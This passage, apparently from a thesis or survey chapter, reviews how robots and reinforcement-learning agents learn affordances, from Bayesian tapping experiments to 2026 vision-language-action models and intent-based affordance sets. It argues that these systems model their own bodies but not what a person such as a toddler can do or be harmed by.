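According to premise 4, an artificial agent can detect affordances for people, whose bodies differ from its own. For more than twenty years, roboticists have been building machines that learn affordances, and some can now open a drawer in a real kitchen without having practised the task. But these machines mostly learn what they can do with their own bodies, and a home robot also has to know what a toddler can do.

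### Objects, actions and effects

In robotics, "affordance" usually means a learned link between an object, an action and an effect. Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2020), in *Affordances in Robotic Tasks*, found these three elements, under various names, in all the work they surveyed. In 2007 Şahin and colleagues wrote the link as

$$(\text{effect}, (\text{entity}, \text{behaviour}))$$

A robot that taps a ball and sees it roll away would store (rolls away, (ball, tap)). If an orange and a tin lying on its side also roll away, the robot can replace "ball" with a class that contains all three.

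Gibson would have disagreed with parts of this. As Jamone, Ugur and colleagues (2018) explain, direct perception in his sense doesn't require a detailed model of the world. A robot has to process its sensor readings somehow, and Ardón and colleagues write that roboticists care more about whether they can put a definition into practice than about what perception essentially is. Gibson's affordances also exist before anyone tries them, while the robot acquires its own by trying things. Finally, the robot has to record an effect, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether an action had worked. (Reinforcement learning researchers keep the effect too, but define it as the outcome the agent intends.)

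The formula leaves out who is acting. This does no harm as long as the robot describes only itself. To record that the step stool lets the toddler reach the tea, it would need another entry:

$$(\text{effect}, (\text{agent}, \text{entity}, \text{behaviour}))$$

The robot can fill in the entries for itself by experiment. It can't do that for the toddler.

### Learning by tapping and grasping

*Action Generation Adapted to Low-Level and High-Level Robot-Object Interaction States* (Maestre, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2019) lists work by Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta from 2003 among the pioneering studies. Fitzpatrick and Metta's humanoid robot tapped objects and recorded how they moved. A toy car rolls along its length and a bottle rolls sideways, so the robot could learn which way to tap each one to make it roll.

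Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Object Affordances*, put objects, actions and effects into a single probabilistic model, which a robot could use to infer any one of them from the other two. Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, in *A computational model of object affordances*, explain the method at greater length. Their humanoid robot, Baltazar, began with a few basic skills. It could grasp, tap and touch, and it could recognise an object's colour, size and shape. It then learned in four steps:

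1. The robot performs an action on an object and records what it senses, such as whether the object moved and whether its hand stayed in contact.
2. It repeats this with other objects and actions, so that each trial adds a row to a table.
3. A program searches for the Bayesian network that best accounts for the table. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. If colour makes no difference to what happens, the best network should have no arrow from colour to the effects.
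4. The program estimates the probability of each effect, given the variables that point to it.

The fourth step amounts to counting outcomes. To avoid extreme estimates from a few trials, the program starts with some imaginary ones, for example one in which the object rolls away and one in which it stays. If the robot then taps a ball 18 times and the ball rolls away 17 times, the estimated probability that it rolls away is (17 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.90.

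Suppose the robot ends up with these probabilities that an object rolls away:

| | Ball | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot taps it | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Robot grasps it | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The ball sometimes slips out of the robot's grasp and rolls away. Suppose also that balls and boxes are equally common, and so are taps and grasps. The robot can then use the table in three ways.

- **To predict the effect.** If it taps a ball, the ball will roll away with probability 0.90.
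- **To identify the object.** If it taps something in poor light and the thing rolls away, the probability that it was a ball is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90.
- **To identify the action.** If somebody does something to a ball and it rolls away, the probability that they tapped it is

$$P(\text{tap} \mid \text{ball, rolls away}) = \frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.20} \approx 0.82$$

Affordances also let a robot learn from people. *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2007) describes a robot that used what it had learned about its own actions to recognise a human demonstration and infer the person's task. One advantage is that the robot's body needn't resemble the demonstrator's, because the robot can look for an action of its own that has the same effect.

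Lopes and his colleagues also discuss what happens when the robot's model is inaccurate. A model can be accurate for the robot but wrong for the person the robot is watching. For example, a toddler drops things more often than the robot does. Suppose a ball rolls away after 60% of her attempts to grasp it and after 90% of her taps, the same rate as for the robot's taps. If the ball rolls away, the probability that she tapped it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60. A robot that used its own table would be 82% sure that she had tapped it, even though there was a 40% chance that she had been trying to pick it up.

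The model could in principle correct for this, because it has variables for the agent's features as well as the object's, and a designer could add hand size. But the robot learns from its own trials, in which its hand is always the same, so it can't learn what difference a smaller hand would make. Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007) acknowledge this limitation in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks* by defining affordances in terms of the robot's own motor and perceptual skills. Uğur likewise reports in *Sağlarlık Öğrenimi İçin Gelişimsel Bir Çerçeve*, a doctoral thesis about robots that learn by exploring, that the affordances were relative to the robots that had learned them.

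Maestre and colleagues later applied this kind of model to a task closer to cooking. In their last experiment, a robot had to heat a croissant to a certain temperature by pressing a button that turned a stove on and off. They mention whether an object is too hot to grasp as an example of a state that a robot might use to choose its next action. What counts as too hot depends on the hand, since a temperature that would burn a person's fingers may not damage a metal gripper.

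### Labelling pictures by use

Computer vision researchers train programs on pictures in which people have marked what each region is for, which is faster than having a robot tap everything in a house. Hassanin, Khan and Tahtali (2018) describe the task in *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding* as assigning a use to every pixel. For example, the outside of a cup gets the label "grasp" and the inside gets "pour". A knife's handle and blade also get different labels, which is more useful to a robot than the single word "knife".

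The program has no experience of grasping or pouring, and the label doesn't specify who can grasp the object. Hassanin and colleagues distinguish affordances, which depend on the actor, from functions, which an object has regardless of who uses it. By that standard, many of these labels describe functions. The researchers also list as an unsolved difficulty that what an object affords can depend on the person in the scene. For example, whether someone can put fruit in the fridge depends on their height.

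### Predicting which object, where and how

Since then, many roboticists have turned to vision-language-action models, neural networks that take images and instructions and output robot movements. These models can recognise an object and still handle it badly, for example by grabbing a skillet by the pan instead of the handle. Two systems from 2026 try to fix this by teaching the network about affordances.

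Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *AffordanceVLA*, started from π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, and added a component that predicts affordances before the robot moves. The resulting network has three parts. The first combines the camera image with the instruction. The second uses the result to make three predictions:

- **Which object to act on.** The network predicts a compressed picture of the target, without the clutter around it.
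- **Where to touch it.** It produces a heatmap over the image, brightest at the best place to make contact.
- **How it sits in space.** It predicts the object's three-dimensional shape, along with ten numbers for its rotation, size and position.

The third part turns all of this into a short sequence of arm movements. Information flows only forwards, so the part that predicts affordances receives no information about the movements it is supposed to help produce.

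Yu and colleagues trained the network in three stages. First, the affordance part learned from 8.8 million examples that marked objects or contact points in pictures, while the other parts stayed fixed. Next, the whole network learned from about 149,000 simulated robot movements. Finally, the researchers trained it on examples from each test. During the last two stages, the network minimised

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{affordance}}$$

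where the first term measures errors in movement and the second measures errors in the three predictions. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the second stage and 0.15 in the third.

The simulated movements came without affordance labels, so other AI models added labels showing where the gripper should make contact to carry out each instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 split the instruction into steps, Qwen3-VL named the part to touch, and further models marked it in the picture. People checked 3,000 of the labels and found no errors.

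| Test | AffordanceVLA | π0 | Another strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: simulated manipulation tasks | 95.8% | 94.4% | F1-VLA: 95.7% |
| CALVIN: five simulated tasks in a row | 75.9% | 60.1% | Seer-Large: 74.0% |
| RoboCasa: 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 65.0% | 62.5% | GR00T-N1.6: 66.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus: changes to cameras, lighting, wording and layout | 62.9% | 45.5% | π0.5: 84.2% |
| Simple tasks with a real arm | 88.3% | 70.8% | Not tested |
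| Harder tasks with a real arm | 82.9% | 44.8% | Not tested |

AffordanceVLA beat π0 on every test, and extra training data doesn't seem to be the only reason. On CALVIN, π0 completed an average of 3.84 tasks in a row and AffordanceVLA completed 4.33. When Yu and colleagues trained the π0 design on the same simulated movements as AffordanceVLA without the affordance predictions, it averaged 3.93. But a version of AffordanceVLA that skipped the second stage scored 86.2% on LIBERO, well below π0. Learning where to touch things didn't help until the network also had enough robot data to learn how to move.

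However, π0.5, a newer model from the same company as π0, scored 21 points higher than AffordanceVLA on LIBERO-Plus, even though it has no separate module for predicting affordances. AffordanceVLA might do better if it were rebuilt on π0.5, but at present a better general model seems to improve performance under changed conditions more than an affordance module does.

On the real arm, AffordanceVLA followed instructions better than π0. When asked to press a toaster's button, π0 often closed its gripper as if to pick something up, and it succeeded in 27% of trials, while AffordanceVLA succeeded in 87%. The arm had between 80 and 200 demonstrations of every task, so these results don't show what it would do with an unfamiliar object.

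Its heatmap changes with the instruction. When the robot looks at a drawer, "pick up the item" and "close the drawer" make different regions bright. The heatmap is therefore closer to an invitation than to one of Gibson's affordances, with the instruction taking the place of a need. The robot represents only the affordances it needs for the current task, which makes it easy to decide which ones to include. But a robot closing the drawer would have no reason to represent that a toddler could climb on the drawer.

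AffordanceVLA's three predictions also leave out the action's effect, which Baltazar's model included. A robot needs to predict effects to foresee a scald or a fall. Some of the same researchers have described a related system, AffordanceWAM (2026), that models actions jointly with the state of the world and so may include effects.

### Affordances inside the network

In *AffordVLA*, Kong, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's network to process images similarly to a second model, the teacher, which specialises in affordances. The robot doesn't output a heatmap or any other description of affordances.

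The teacher has two parts. Given a picture and the instruction "hammer the nail with the hammer", a vision-language model first names the relevant part, such as the hammer's handle. A model for outlining objects then finds that part in the picture. While it does so, it computes a list of numbers $z_i$ for each small region $i$ of the image. The robot's network has its own list for the same region, which a small extra network converts into a comparable list $x_i$. Training rewards the robot's network for making the two lists point in the same direction:

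$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, z_i)$$

Kong and colleagues add half of this quantity to the usual error in the robot's movements. They apply it at the twelfth of the network's eighteen layers, where they expect the network to have identified what is in the image without losing the visual detail. They remove the teacher after training.

They tested the teacher alone on AGD20K, a collection of pictures labelled by use, using object categories that the benchmark reserves for testing. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, the teacher scored 0.905. The best competing method scored 1.034, even though it had trained on labelled pictures and the teacher hadn't. But the objects were new only in a limited sense, because they include bicycles, cups and knives, and the large models inside the teacher had almost certainly been trained on pictures of such things.

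The robot learned five simulated tasks from 50 demonstrations each, then attempted each task 100 times in tidy scenes and 100 times in cluttered ones. It succeeded 61.2% of the time in tidy scenes, compared with 46.4% for the best rival, and 28.8% of the time in cluttered scenes, compared with 10.2%. Some of this lead may come from the base model, because AffordVLA uses the vision-language part of π0.5, while the simulated comparison included only the older π0. But the teacher seems to help too, since a version without it did worse.

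In eight tasks with a real arm, Kong and colleagues tried the more obvious method of giving π0.5 the teacher's outlines as an extra image. This made π0.5 worse at most of the tasks and slowed the robot from 12.5 decisions per second to 4.8. With AffordVLA, the robot made 12.4 decisions per second.

An agent's ontology is harder to inspect with AffordVLA's method than with AffordanceVLA's. An engineer can look at AffordanceVLA's heatmap and see that it has marked the wrong end of a knife. AffordVLA represents affordances as patterns in the network's internal numbers, which the engineer would first have to find a way to decode.

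### Learning from videos of people

Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, but videos of people cooking and cleaning are plentiful. *VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) extracted affordances from about 204,000 episodes of first-person video. A vision-language model picked out the moments of contact. Other programs located the fingertips, outlined the object and marked where the two overlapped. They also reconstructed the hand's pose and its path through space. The researchers then painted the person out of the images, so that their model had to predict the contact from the scene alone.

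Given a picture and an instruction, VLAff predicts a heatmap of where to touch, the pose of a human hand, and the path the hand would take. Separate software converts the hand pose into a position for the robot's gripper. To choose a path, the system gets a rough direction, such as "pull backwards", from a language model, generates several paths, and favours those that follow that direction and don't hit anything.

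Oh and colleagues tested VLAff without giving it any practice at the tasks. In simulation it succeeded in 83% of attempts, slightly less than the 85% of VidBot, another system that learned from videos of people. On real robots in real kitchens, it did better than all its rivals:

| Real task | VLAff | VidBot | VRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Pick up a bucket | 60% | 60% | 40% |
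| Open a pot lid | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Take a pan | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Pick up a kettle | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 68% | 52% | 28% |

With ten attempts per task, the averages for VLAff and VidBot correspond to 34 and 26 successes, a difference that could be due to chance. VLAff's lead over VRB, an earlier system that predicts contact points, is much more convincing. Drawers and kettles are presumably common in the videos, so the experiment mainly tests whether the systems work in new kitchens, not whether they can handle new kinds of object.

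In another experiment, a robot practised opening a fridge and was rewarded for following VLAff's predictions. It never succeeded without the heatmap. Removing the hand pose only slightly reduced its performance, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the difference between human hands and grippers.

### One mug and four hands

The tests described so far measure whether a robot can complete a task with its own gripper. Even two grippers can differ in what they can do with the same object. Yu and colleagues used a gripper that opens 50 mm, and Kong and colleagues used one that opens 85 mm. Gibson's test for grasping compares an object's width with the span of the hand. If the mug of tea is 80 mm across, only the second gripper can hold it around the body by this test.

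| | 50 mm gripper | 85 mm gripper | Adult | Toddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a cold mug around the body | Impossible | Possible | Easy | Possible with both hands |
| Holding it around the body when it is full of fresh tea | Impossible | Possible | Painful | Dangerous |
| Holding the full mug by the handle | Possible | Possible | Easy | Likely to spill |

A robot can't infer the last two columns from the first two. It would learn from its own trials that the mug's temperature makes no difference to grasping, just as Baltazar could learn that colour makes no difference to rolling. This would be correct for the robot, but it might then carry the mug by the handle and offer the adult the hot side.

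AffordanceVLA, AffordVLA and VLAff all learn by matching examples of movements, contact regions or hand poses. None of their training objectives penalizes hurting someone, so more training of the same kind wouldn't teach them to avoid it. Engineers could add such a penalty, but they would need data about what hurts people.

Videos of people supply some of what is missing. VLAff learns from videos of human hands, so it predicts how a *person* would take hold of something. On test scenes from the same video collections, its heatmaps matched the places people touched better than those of four other systems. The match was still rough, with only about 12% overlap between predicted and actual regions. The predicted hand pose mattered little to the robot learning to open a fridge, but it is the part of VLAff most relevant to premise 4. A robot could use it to predict which side of the mug the adult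 will reach for, and turn the handle towards her.

But VLAff in effect predicts the grasp of a typical person in the videos, because it doesn't represent whose hand it is predicting. It describes a grasp with 96 numbers, which give the rotation of the wrist and fifteen finger joints but not the size of the hand. Because the researchers painted the person out of the pictures, the model can't learn that a child would use two hands where an adult uses one, or that someone with arthritis would grip a bottle cap differently.

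VLAff's training data also record what people did, which is only a small part of what they could do. Suppose a woman walks only through gaps at least 50 cm wide. She always gets through, so a robot that watched her couldn't tell whether her limit was 47 cm or 40 cm. To find the limit, it would need to see her fail or hear why she went another way. Failures and injuries are probably rare in videos of people cooking and cleaning. VLAff's labels also cover contact, grasp and movement but not whether an attempt succeeded or hurt anyone, so a toddler pulling a mug off the counter would look like a successful grasp.

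### Adding the person to the model

The three systems from 2026 all take images and an instruction as input, and AffordanceVLA and AffordVLA also take the state of the robot's own arm. None of them takes a description of a bystander's body. This is a design choice, and nothing in the methods rules out adding a model of other people.

Baltazar's arithmetic would work for people if the robot had the right counts. Suppose the robot is estimating whether a toddler can climb onto a 25 cm stool, and it has records of ten attempts by other toddlers with legs about as long as hers, seven of which succeeded. It can use these records in place of the imaginary trials. If it then sees her succeed once in five attempts, it estimates her chance of success at (7 + 1) / (10 + 5), or about 53%. As it sees more of her attempts, the other children's records matter less. The robot would also have to give less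 weight to her older attempts, because a toddler's climbing improves from month to month.

Learning what a person can do is difficult because the robot should prevent the attempts that would teach it the most. The robot Baltazar could drop a ball a hundred times to learn how often it slips, but a robot watching a toddler can't let her fall off a stool to improve its estimate of what she can climb. It has to learn from safer events, such as her climbing onto a sofa cushion of the same height.

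## Affordances defined by intended outcomes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to earn as much reward as it can. Researchers in this field have defined affordances exactly and proved theorems about what an agent gains and loses by modelling only affordances. These theorems bear on premise 5, which holds that an agent can select the affordances worth modelling and fit them in a finite model.

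The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can earn at most 1 per step, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

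### Intents and affordance sets

A Markov decision process normally allows every action in every state, even driving into a wall. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, wanted agents to consider only actions that would succeed, so they needed a definition of success. They give each action $a$ an intent $I_a$. For each state, the intent is the probability distribution over next states that the action should bring about. The affordance set then contains every pair of state and action for which the real outcome is close enough to the intended one:

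$$AF = \{(s,a) : d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon\}$$

To get the distance $d$, we add up the absolute differences between the intended and real probabilities of each outcome and halve the total. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner moves around a grid of floor cells, and the intent of "left" is to end up one cell to the left. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.15, the affordance set includes some cells and not others:

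| Where the robot is | What happens when it tries to move left | Distance from the intent | Does the cell afford moving left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | Moves left every time | 0 | Yes |
| Damp floor | Moves left 90% of the time, otherwise stays put | ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 | Yes |
| Wet floor | Moves left 70% of the time, otherwise stays put | ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 | No |
| Right next to a partition wall | Stays put every time | ½ (1 + 1) = 1 | No |

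In an empty, dry room of 5 × 5 cells, a robot that can move in four directions has 100 state-action pairs. In 20 of these, it would run into a wall, so it has to model only the other 80.

This definition does not depend on reward. In an example from Khetarpal and colleagues, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should be going to sleep soon. Gibson similarly held that a postbox affords mailing letters even to someone with nothing to send.

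### How far an agent can trust its intents

An agent could skip learning what its actions do and assume that each one achieves its intent. Khetarpal and colleagues proved a limit on how much value this can cost, compared with the best possible policy:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\,\varepsilon\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\varepsilon$ is the unhalved sum of the differences in probability for the state and action where that sum is largest.

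With $\gamma$ = 0.9, $R_{\max}$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the limit is 1.8, out of a maximum value of 10. The loss builds up in three steps:

1. A mistake of 0.01 about the next state can change the estimated value of an action by up to 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09.
2. The agent can make a similar mistake at every later step. After discounting, this multiplies the error by 10, to 0.9.
3. The agent may underrate the best policy by 0.9 and overrate the policy it chooses by 0.9, so it can lose 1.8.

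If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the limit is 9, which guarantees almost nothing. On the damp floor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the limit is 36, which is more than the agent could lose. Both limits assume the worst case, in which every mistake does as much damage as it can.

The theorem's bound also uses the largest mismatch over all states and actions. The mismatch is as large as possible next to the partition, so the bound is useful only if we exclude state-action pairs outside the affordance set. But then it doesn't cover what the agent loses if the best policy needs one of the excluded pairs.

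### Fewer actions, less data

An agent that learns the results of its actions from experience faces a trade-off. A large affordance set gives it more to learn, so with little data it will be wrong about many actions. A small set is easier to learn but may omit an action necessary for a good policy.

Khetarpal and colleagues proved a second limit for this case, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

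$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2\,|AF|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$$

$N$ is the amount of data, $|AF|$ is the number of pairs in the affordance set, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the agent might end up with. In the 5 × 5 room, four actions per cell allow up to $4^{25}$ policies (about a quadrillion), while two actions per cell allow about $2^{25}$ (34 million). With $\delta$ = 0.05, the part of the limit that depends on data falls to 1 when $N$ is about 860,000 for four actions per cell and 500,000 for two. Both figures are far too high for such a small room, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

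Experiments in a simulated maze of 19 × 19 cells showed the same trade-off. When the agent had data from only 25 to 200 short random walks, it planned best with a medium-sized affordance set. With more data, larger sets worked better.

A model that covers only an affordance set is partial, because it predicts the results of only some actions in some states. Partial models can also be more accurate where they apply. In another experiment, an agent moved around a box with a wall down the middle. Five neural networks, the full models, learned to predict the results of all its moves, and five partial models learned only from moves that achieved an intent. All ten were then tested on a longer move than any in the training data. When the move was away from the wall, only one full model predicted well, while all five partial models made reasonable predictions. The partial models had needed to learn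 only that a push moves the agent by a certain amount, without the exceptions near walls. When the move was into the wall, the full models predicted that the agent would pass through it. The partial models made no prediction, because a separate network had correctly ruled the move out.

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extended intents to actions that take many steps, such as driving to a corner and picking up a passenger. The simulated taxi had 500 states and 75 such actions, or 37,500 state-action pairs. The researchers cut these to 4,000 by hand, keeping only pickups and drop-offs at the four places where passengers travel. A network that learned which pairs achieved the same intents cut them to 2,000, and the taxi then needed less data to learn its job. Almost all the benefit came from using the smaller set to learn the model. Using it only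 for planning, with a model already learned, made no difference to the success rate.

### What a competent agent must already know

Many current agents have no explicit model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks must contain one anyway, in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices.

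The proof uses either-or tasks. Suppose we want to recover, from a robot's policy, its estimate of the probability that a mug stays upright when the robot sets it on a tray. We give the robot a task that involves setting the mug down 100 times and can be completed in either of two ways. The first requires the mug to stay upright at most $k$ times, and the second requires it to stay upright more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent robot chooses the one more likely to succeed. If we raise $k$ from 0 to 100 and the robot switches from the second way to the first at about 90, its policy encodes an estimate of about 0.9.

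Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, adapted this proof to affordances. An agent that is competent with the actions its surroundings afford must contain a partial model of those actions. The agent may also fail badly at some tasks, as long as this is rare enough. If each task involves $m$ repetitions, and the agent's chance of success is usually within $\zeta$ of the best possible, the typical error in a probability is at most

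$$\phi = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{m(1-\zeta)}}$$

For 100 repetitions and $\zeta$ = 0.1, this is about 0.055. Larger errors are possible, but their probability falls exponentially with their size.

Both proofs assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that it can get from any state to any other. The second assumption doesn't hold in a kitchen, where no action can put scattered ashes back in an urn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, extending the result to randomness and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may have no world model.

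More importantly for premise 4, the partial model covers only the results of the agent's own actions. A robot could be excellent at carrying mugs while its model contains no information about what happens when a toddler carries one.

### Searching with a language model

A planner that considers fewer actions can find a solution much sooner. Suppose only one sequence of $L$ actions completes a task, and the agent tries sequences at random. It needs $n^L$ attempts on average if it chooses among all $n$ possible actions at each step, but only $k^L$ if it chooses among the $k$ afforded ones. If the solution includes an action outside the affordance set, however, the agent will never find it, so Khetarpal and colleagues keep some probability for the other actions. The table gives the average number of attempts for a six-step task with 20 possible actions, four of them afforded.

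| | All 20 actions | Only the 4 afforded | The 4 afforded, with a 1 in 6 chance of another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps are in the set | 64,000,000 | 4,096 | About 12,200 |
| One step is outside the set | 64,000,000 | Never succeeds | About 245,000 |

The best probability to keep depends on how many steps are outside the set, which the agent doesn't know. An adaptive version therefore picks the probability at random before each attempt. For $L$ steps, it needs at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many attempts as the best fixed choice, or about 41 times for six steps. This makes an incomplete affordance set much less dangerous, which partly answers the worry that nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, though the missing action must be one of the original 20.

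Khetarpal and colleagues tried this approach on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each move, and a search program used the predictions to plan. The full version could consider any move. In the partial version, the language model first listed the moves that the blocks afforded. In a third version, a program supplied a perfect list of these moves.

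| | Full model | Partial model | Partial model with perfect affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks: search score | 0.0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 blocks: steps to finish | Didn't finish | 5 | 2 |
| 3 blocks: calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| 5 blocks: reward from carrying out the plan | 0.79 | 1.56 | Not tested |
| 7 blocks: reward from carrying out the plan | −0.84 | 0.21 | Not tested |

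The partial model did better, but the results are averages of only four runs in a simulator. The search could also explore only four branches, which severely limits a program that considers every move. With seven blocks, the two models' search scores were so close that the difference could easily be due to chance. The partial model also didn't reduce the total number of calls to the language model, because listing the affordances took up the calls that the shorter search saved.

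In a separate test, incorrect affordances in the list made the search program fail even though it had a perfect simulator for its predictions.

The researchers handwrote four rules in the language model's prompt and called them intents. For example, a block can move only if it is on the table and nothing is on top of it. This rule states when an action is possible, so it gives the model part of the answer. It doesn't meet the researchers' own definition of an intent, which requires a distribution over outcomes. They acknowledge that having to specify intents in a prompt is a limitation.

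### Where intents come from

The definition of an affordance set works with any intents, so which actions a state affords depends on the intents someone chooses. If the intent of "left" were to stay put, only cells with a wall on their left would afford moving left. If the intent of every action were whatever actually happens, every action would be afforded everywhere.

In 2020, Khetarpal and colleagues suggested that intents could come from a person, a planning program or learning, but in their experiments they specified the intents in advance. The 2021 work on the taxi also left learning intents to future research. An agent might learn to prefer outcomes that are easy to predict or that lead to reward, but it would not learn from either preference which outcomes matter to the people around it.

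If an action's intended outcome is an empty container, an urn of ashes and a jar of flour both afford that action. A designer could subtract reward for emptying the urn, but she would first have to know that the ashes matter.

Harms are missing for a different reason. Affordances defined by intent include a harm only if someone specifies it as an intended outcome, whereas Gibson's are "for good or ill". When the toddler climbs the stool to get a biscuit, nobody intends her to pull the tea over, so that outcome is left out. Khetarpal and colleagues mention modelling the long-term side effects of actions that match no intent, but only as a possible extension.

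### Putting a person in the definition

To cover what the kitchen affords a person $h$, we can replace the robot's actions and intents with hers. None of the papers above contains the following definition, which is a construction made here to find out what premise 4 would require:

$$AF_h = \{(s,a) : d\big(I_{h,a}(s),\, P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon\}$$

$P_h$ is now the probability of each outcome when this particular person attempts the action.

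This version still doesn't deal with harm. Suppose that when the toddler tries to climb to the counter, she fails half the time, gets up safely 47% of the time and pulls the tea over 3% of the time. The distance from the intent "gets up safely" is 0.53, so with a tolerance of 0.15 the stool doesn't afford climbing. The distance from "pulls the tea over" is 0.97, so the stool doesn't afford that either, and the robot would ignore a 3% chance of a serious burn.

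A better version drops the distance and gives each kind of outcome its own threshold. Let $G$ be a set of outcomes that someone cares about, and $\theta_G$ the lowest probability worth recording:

$$(s,a,G) \in AF_h \iff P_h(s' \in G \mid s,a) \ge \theta_G$$

If the threshold is 0.001 for a burn and 0.9 for reaching a shelf, the robot will record that the toddler could burn herself and won't count on her to fetch a cup. To use this definition, a robot would need several kinds of information:

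- **Actions.** It needs a list of what each person might attempt, including things she shouldn't do, such as climbing an open drawer.
- **Results.** It needs records of what happened when she, or people with similar bodies and skills, attempted these actions. The records must include failures and injuries.
- **Outcomes.** Someone has to say which outcomes matter. An adult can say so for herself, but a toddler needs her parents to do it.
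- **Thresholds.** Someone has to decide how small a risk is worth recording.

The robot could learn much of the first two by observation, but the last two are value judgements.

The designer must also decide which states the model can distinguish before specifying an affordance set, because the set selects pairs from $S \times A$. That decision is most of what an ontology is. Affordances could simplify the ontology afterwards, because the robot could merge any two states in which everyone has the same chance of every listed outcome. It might treat a bucket and a stool as one kind of thing, "a step for the toddler". But it might also merge a full urn with a full flour jar, unless someone had listed losing the mother's ashes as an outcome and given the robot a way to represent whose ashes they are.

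Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid choosing outcomes by considering a very wide range of possible goals. For each goal $g$, they calculate the discounted probability $C_h^g$ that person $h$ would attain it, given a model of how people with that goal behave. They then combine these into a measure of her power:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^2$$

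A person who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If a robot takes away her step stool and two of the goals become impossible, her power falls to 1 bit. The robot's objective is to increase people's power over the long term, with more weight on people who have little. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a robot would protect people from harm without separate instructions to do so.

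The robot doesn't need to know what anyone currently wants, which is an advantage over a list of intents. But the formula counts all goals equally. Under the formula, the adult would lose no more power if a robot prevented her from scattering her mother's ashes at sea than if it prevented her from putting a mug to the left of a plate. A designer could leave trivial goals out of the list, but would again have to choose what matters.

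*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a related method that rewards language model assistants for increasing a person's ability to bring about the changes she wants. A study with 18 people compared an assistant trained this way with a strong alternative. The method uses existing text instead of human ratings, which makes it more practical for text, but a kitchen robot would still need to know what people can do with their bodies.

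### What a person is likely to try

A robot also has to predict which possible actions people will attempt. In a candidate explanation from human-computer interaction, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Rediscovering Affordance* that people learn affordances through reward. Someone who sees a knob associates it with certain movements and with how well each is likely to work. If turning it does nothing, she expects less from turning and tries something else.

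They tested this with a 3D-printed device that looked like a slider but worked only as a button. Of 24 participants, 22 first thought it would slide. Participants could try one action per round, and 23 worked out within two to four rounds that they should press it. A simulated robot arm that had already learned to use ordinary buttons and sliders also learned to press the device, but only after nearly 40 updates to its policy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people have handled buttons all their lives. Participants said that after the first failure they relied mainly on imagining movements, and less on recognising the object or comparing its size with their hands.

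In this experiment, reward specified the intended outcome, as intents do in the work of Khetarpal and colleagues. The researchers defined success by giving the robot arm 1 point for pressing the button 2 cm down, and they also supplied the labels "press" and "slide". The robot learned only how to succeed by that definition.

Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, developed this into a general theory. Computational rationality is the idea that people make the best decisions they can with limited information, time and mental effort. Liao and Holz distinguish external affordances, which are what someone can physically do, from internal affordances, which are her estimates of what she can do. An internal affordance has three parts:

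$$\langle \text{action},\ \text{confidence},\ \text{predicted utility} \rangle$$

A person's confidence is how likely she thinks she is to succeed, and her predicted utility is how good she expects the result to be, given her goals. A false affordance is an internal affordance with no external counterpart.

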